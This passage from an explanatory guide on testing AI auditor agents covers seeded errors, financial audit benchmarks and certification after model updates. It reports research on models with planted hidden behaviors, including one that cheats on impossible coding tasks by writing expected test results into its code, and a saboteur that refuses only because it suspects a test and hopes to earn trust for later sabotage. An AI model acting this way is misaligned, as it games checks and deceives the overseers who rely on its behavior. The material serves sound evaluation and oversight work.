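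Three saboteurs is also a very small sample. If we treat it as random, catching all three rules out only miss rates above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result is stronger evidence than the sample size alone would provide because the researcher found explicit statements of intent, but these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

### Why the agent has to gather its own evidence

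A test that gives the agent a prepared file and asks for a verdict is easier to run, but it leaves out the search, and a model may also judge its own work differently from prepared examples. In *AuditBench*, when the agent had to write its own texts for the text-continuation tool, it did no better than without the tool, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. Testing the tool alone would have made the whole system look much better than it was.

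Agents also failed to interpret evidence they already had. In one case, the target model's planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool pointed to patterns typical of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never tried an impossible programming problem. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as it talked, and the agents mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. A prepared file tends to make the right hypothesis easier to think of, because whoever selects the documents already knows what is wrong.

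The operator should therefore place a seeded error in the records, not in a file for the judge. For the payments agent, this means changing the date in a copy of the approval system and letting the agent plan, search, take notes and conclude as usual. If the agent misses the error, the operator can give the same model the decisive documents in a fresh context. A correct verdict suggests the problem lay in the search, the notes or the long conversation, while a wrong one suggests the model doesn't understand the rule.

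### Tests on financial audit and compliance work

The first benchmarks for AI auditors covered parts of an audit. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) gave an agent a company's transaction data and had it look up accounting standards, judge whether the financial statements were correct, and fix any errors. *FinAuditing* (2025) tested reasoning across linked documents in companies' structured filings.

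The tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*, from September 2026, are closer to the work of a junior auditor. Each task gives the agent a workpaper to fill in and a folder of planning documents, company records and outside evidence, with an average of 179 files per company. The agent has to choose which files to open. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the correct answers, and the grading covers about ten points per workpaper.

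Claude Opus 5.5 got 96 percent of these points right, but only 69 percent of its workpapers were right on every point. The two figures are consistent, since ten independent checks at 96 percent would all succeed about 65 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66 percent and the other nine models between 28 and 47 percent. The kind of work mattered even more than the model. Averaged over all eleven models, the pass rates were:

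| Workpaper | Passed on every point |
|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 95 percent |
| Accounts payable | 68 percent |
| Cash | 56 percent |
| Journal entries selected for risk | 17 percent |
| Revenue | 8 percent |
| Accounts receivable | 4 percent |

An agent that does well on journal entries may be useless for revenue. The median run took 7 to 12 minutes, depending on the workpaper, while auditors would have needed an estimated 2 to 12 hours. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often human auditors pass the benchmark, so it can't show whether the agents are more or less accurate than the people they would assist.

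The grading also leaves out parts of a workpaper where information is missing or faulty, to avoid penalizing agents for flaws in the invented records. The pass rates are therefore poor evidence of whether an agent recognizes gaps, which the auditors saw agents fail to do.

In a second set of tasks, ten models reviewed and corrected 45 finished workpapers, 13 of which were right on every point at the start. That number rose to 28 after review by Claude Opus 5.5 and to only 15 after review by GPT-6 Astra. Every model increased the total, but some workpapers were worse after review. An operator who adds an AI reviewer should therefore include some work known to be correct and count how much of it the reviewer spoils.

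Xue's test shows why auditors must also be tested on clean cases, which contain no violations. As in a compliance check, the auditor compares logged actions with stated rules. A violation might be an AI trading agent approving a larger holding than the limit allows. Xue made three versions of each of 100 cases, with zero, one and two violations. DeepSeek V4 Pro found the violation in 90 to 97 percent of the single-violation cases, depending on the type of log. But it also reported violations in 98 of the 100 clean cases, and only about 15 percent of all its findings were correct. GLM-5, the other auditor in the test, reported violations in 45 clean cases.

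A second violation often made the first one harder to find. The share of cases in which the auditor reported the first violation fell in five of the six combinations of auditor and log type, typically by about 27 percentage points, and three of the declines were statistically clear. A real transaction can easily contain several errors, so a test with only one error per case may overstate what the auditor will catch.

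In an earlier version of the cases with two violations, naming the relevant rule in the instructions raised the share of violations found from about 30 percent to 83 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 93 percent for GLM-5. This result supports giving an agent a written list of possible failures, although Xue did not report the accompanying number of false alarms.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

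People who plant errors to test an auditor tend to choose errors they can imagine, and a clever fraudster may do something they haven't thought of. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 post that planted behaviors may not be representative of flaws that arise on their own.

The way researchers plant a flaw affects the score. *AuditBench* tested its investigator on the same 14 behaviors, planted in different ways. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51 percent of runs when the models had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, and in 22 percent when they had learned it from example conversations and had received the stronger training.

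Artificial flaws are not always easier to find than natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models from earlier studies and found that planting a flaw had often damaged them in other ways. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. When the researchers retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, one interpretability tool's results tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

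Software engineering offers some support for using seeded errors. Developers have long planted faults in programs to see whether their tests catch them, and Xue cites a 2014 study in which tests that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones. The study looked at ordinary programs, and nobody has shown the same for AI auditors.

Operators can also use errors that really happened. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) draws on company filings and enforcement cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the models it tested struggled to connect the figures, management's explanations and the type of fraud. Real cases also have drawbacks, because a model may have read about a famous fraud during training and, with a fixed set of filings, cannot ask for more evidence as an auditor would.

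A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the payments agent misses simple late approvals, it will almost certainly miss subtle ones, but finding all 59 shows only that it can find late approvals like those in the test. The operator can make the test harder by asking someone who knows the company's past mistakes to write the errors without seeing the agent's instructions, and by putting two errors in some payments.

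### Whether a model can recognize a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In one transcript that Treutlein and colleagues published, a saboteur was ordered to release another model without permission. It considered whether the situation was real or a test, reasoned that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for later sabotage, and refused. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior, but the auditors could read the reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of the models to notice tests and behave well in them, and they list this as future work.

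Here the model under audit recognized that it might be in a test. An AI auditor could do the same and search more thoroughly when a folder looks artificial. Invented company names and unusually tidy records may resemble tasks from its training, where thoroughness earned a reward, so it could behave this way without a hidden motive.

The best remedy is to mix seeded errors into ordinary work. Suppose the accounts department runs the payments agent every week. Before each run, a program can copy the ledger and supporting records, choose three proper payments at random, turn them into deviations in the copy, and list them. After the run, it compares the agent's findings with the list and removes the seeded items from the report. The agent checks 3 altered payments among hundreds of real ones, and after 20 weeks the operator has 60 results from real conditions. The program must never alter the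 company's own records, and someone other than the clerk who reviews the findings should keep the list.

### Certification, and what happens after an update

The FRC's guidance describes how an audit firm might certify an AI tool before its staff use it. The firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarizing contracts does not cover testing payments. This rule is sensible because pass rates in *FinancialAuditBench* varied widely with the type of workpaper.

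Certification can cover what goes into the tool, how its parts work together and what comes out. Firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data or internal logic, so the FRC says testing the output may matter more than it does for other software. It suggests four groups of test cases: ordinary ones, unusual ones, a diverse range to reveal unexpected weaknesses, and cases aimed at known problems such as overconfidence. Cases with a missing document would fit in the last group. The guidance leaves the acceptable error rate to the firm's judgment, which depends partly on how closely people will review the output.

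A firm may also release a tool to a few teams before full certification. The FRC notes that these teams often carry out the full traditional procedure alongside the tool, which lets the firm compare the results on real clients' records. The human result can also be wrong, so someone should investigate every difference before concluding that the tool made a mistake.

The certificate applies to the system the firm tested. A firm may decide to recertify when an update materially changes the tool's performance, when staff want to use it for something substantially different, when problems appear, when the rules change, or after a certain time. The FRC also advises firms to control whether and how updates reach their tools.

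A firm is safer treating any updated model as a new auditor, because it can't know whether the update has materially changed performance until it tests the model. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 43.6 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.2 percent at the same reasoning setting, so switching to the newer model would not have improved the pass rate. Changing only the setting made a much larger difference. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 percent of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 71 percent at the highest. If an employee lowers the effort to save money, it is therefore safer to treat the same model as a new auditor too.

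Repeating the test costs little. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $3.30 and 11 minutes per workpaper, so 59 runs would cost about $195. Preparing the cases costs much more, since auditors spent over 1,100 hours developing and reviewing *FinancialAuditBench*. A firm will therefore want to reuse its cases, but if developers adjust the agent until it passes them, the result no longer shows how it will do on new ones. Anthropic had this problem with its investigator, which it developed and tested on the same hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models to develop their tools. A firm can similarly keep one set of cases for fixing the agent and a secret set for certification, and replace cases that have become known.

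International guidance on these steps is still incomplete. The first guide in the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, which applies the existing standards on quality management, came out on November 11, 2026. It covers what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life, the responsibilities of the firm and the audit team, and how to assess the risks. The IAASB plans to publish a guide in January or February 2027 on what firms should do before they put a tool into use, and another in July or August on how to monitor tools in use and correct problems.

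Until then, the FRC's brief advice on monitoring is a reasonable starting point. It suggests tracking the quality and consistency of a tool's output, patterns in its failures and any unexpected behavior. The weekly seeded payments would supply much of this information if the operator restarted the count after every update. Otherwise, 40 successes by the old model and 20 by the new one would look like a passed test, even though the new model's 20 successes rule out only miss rates above about 14 percent.
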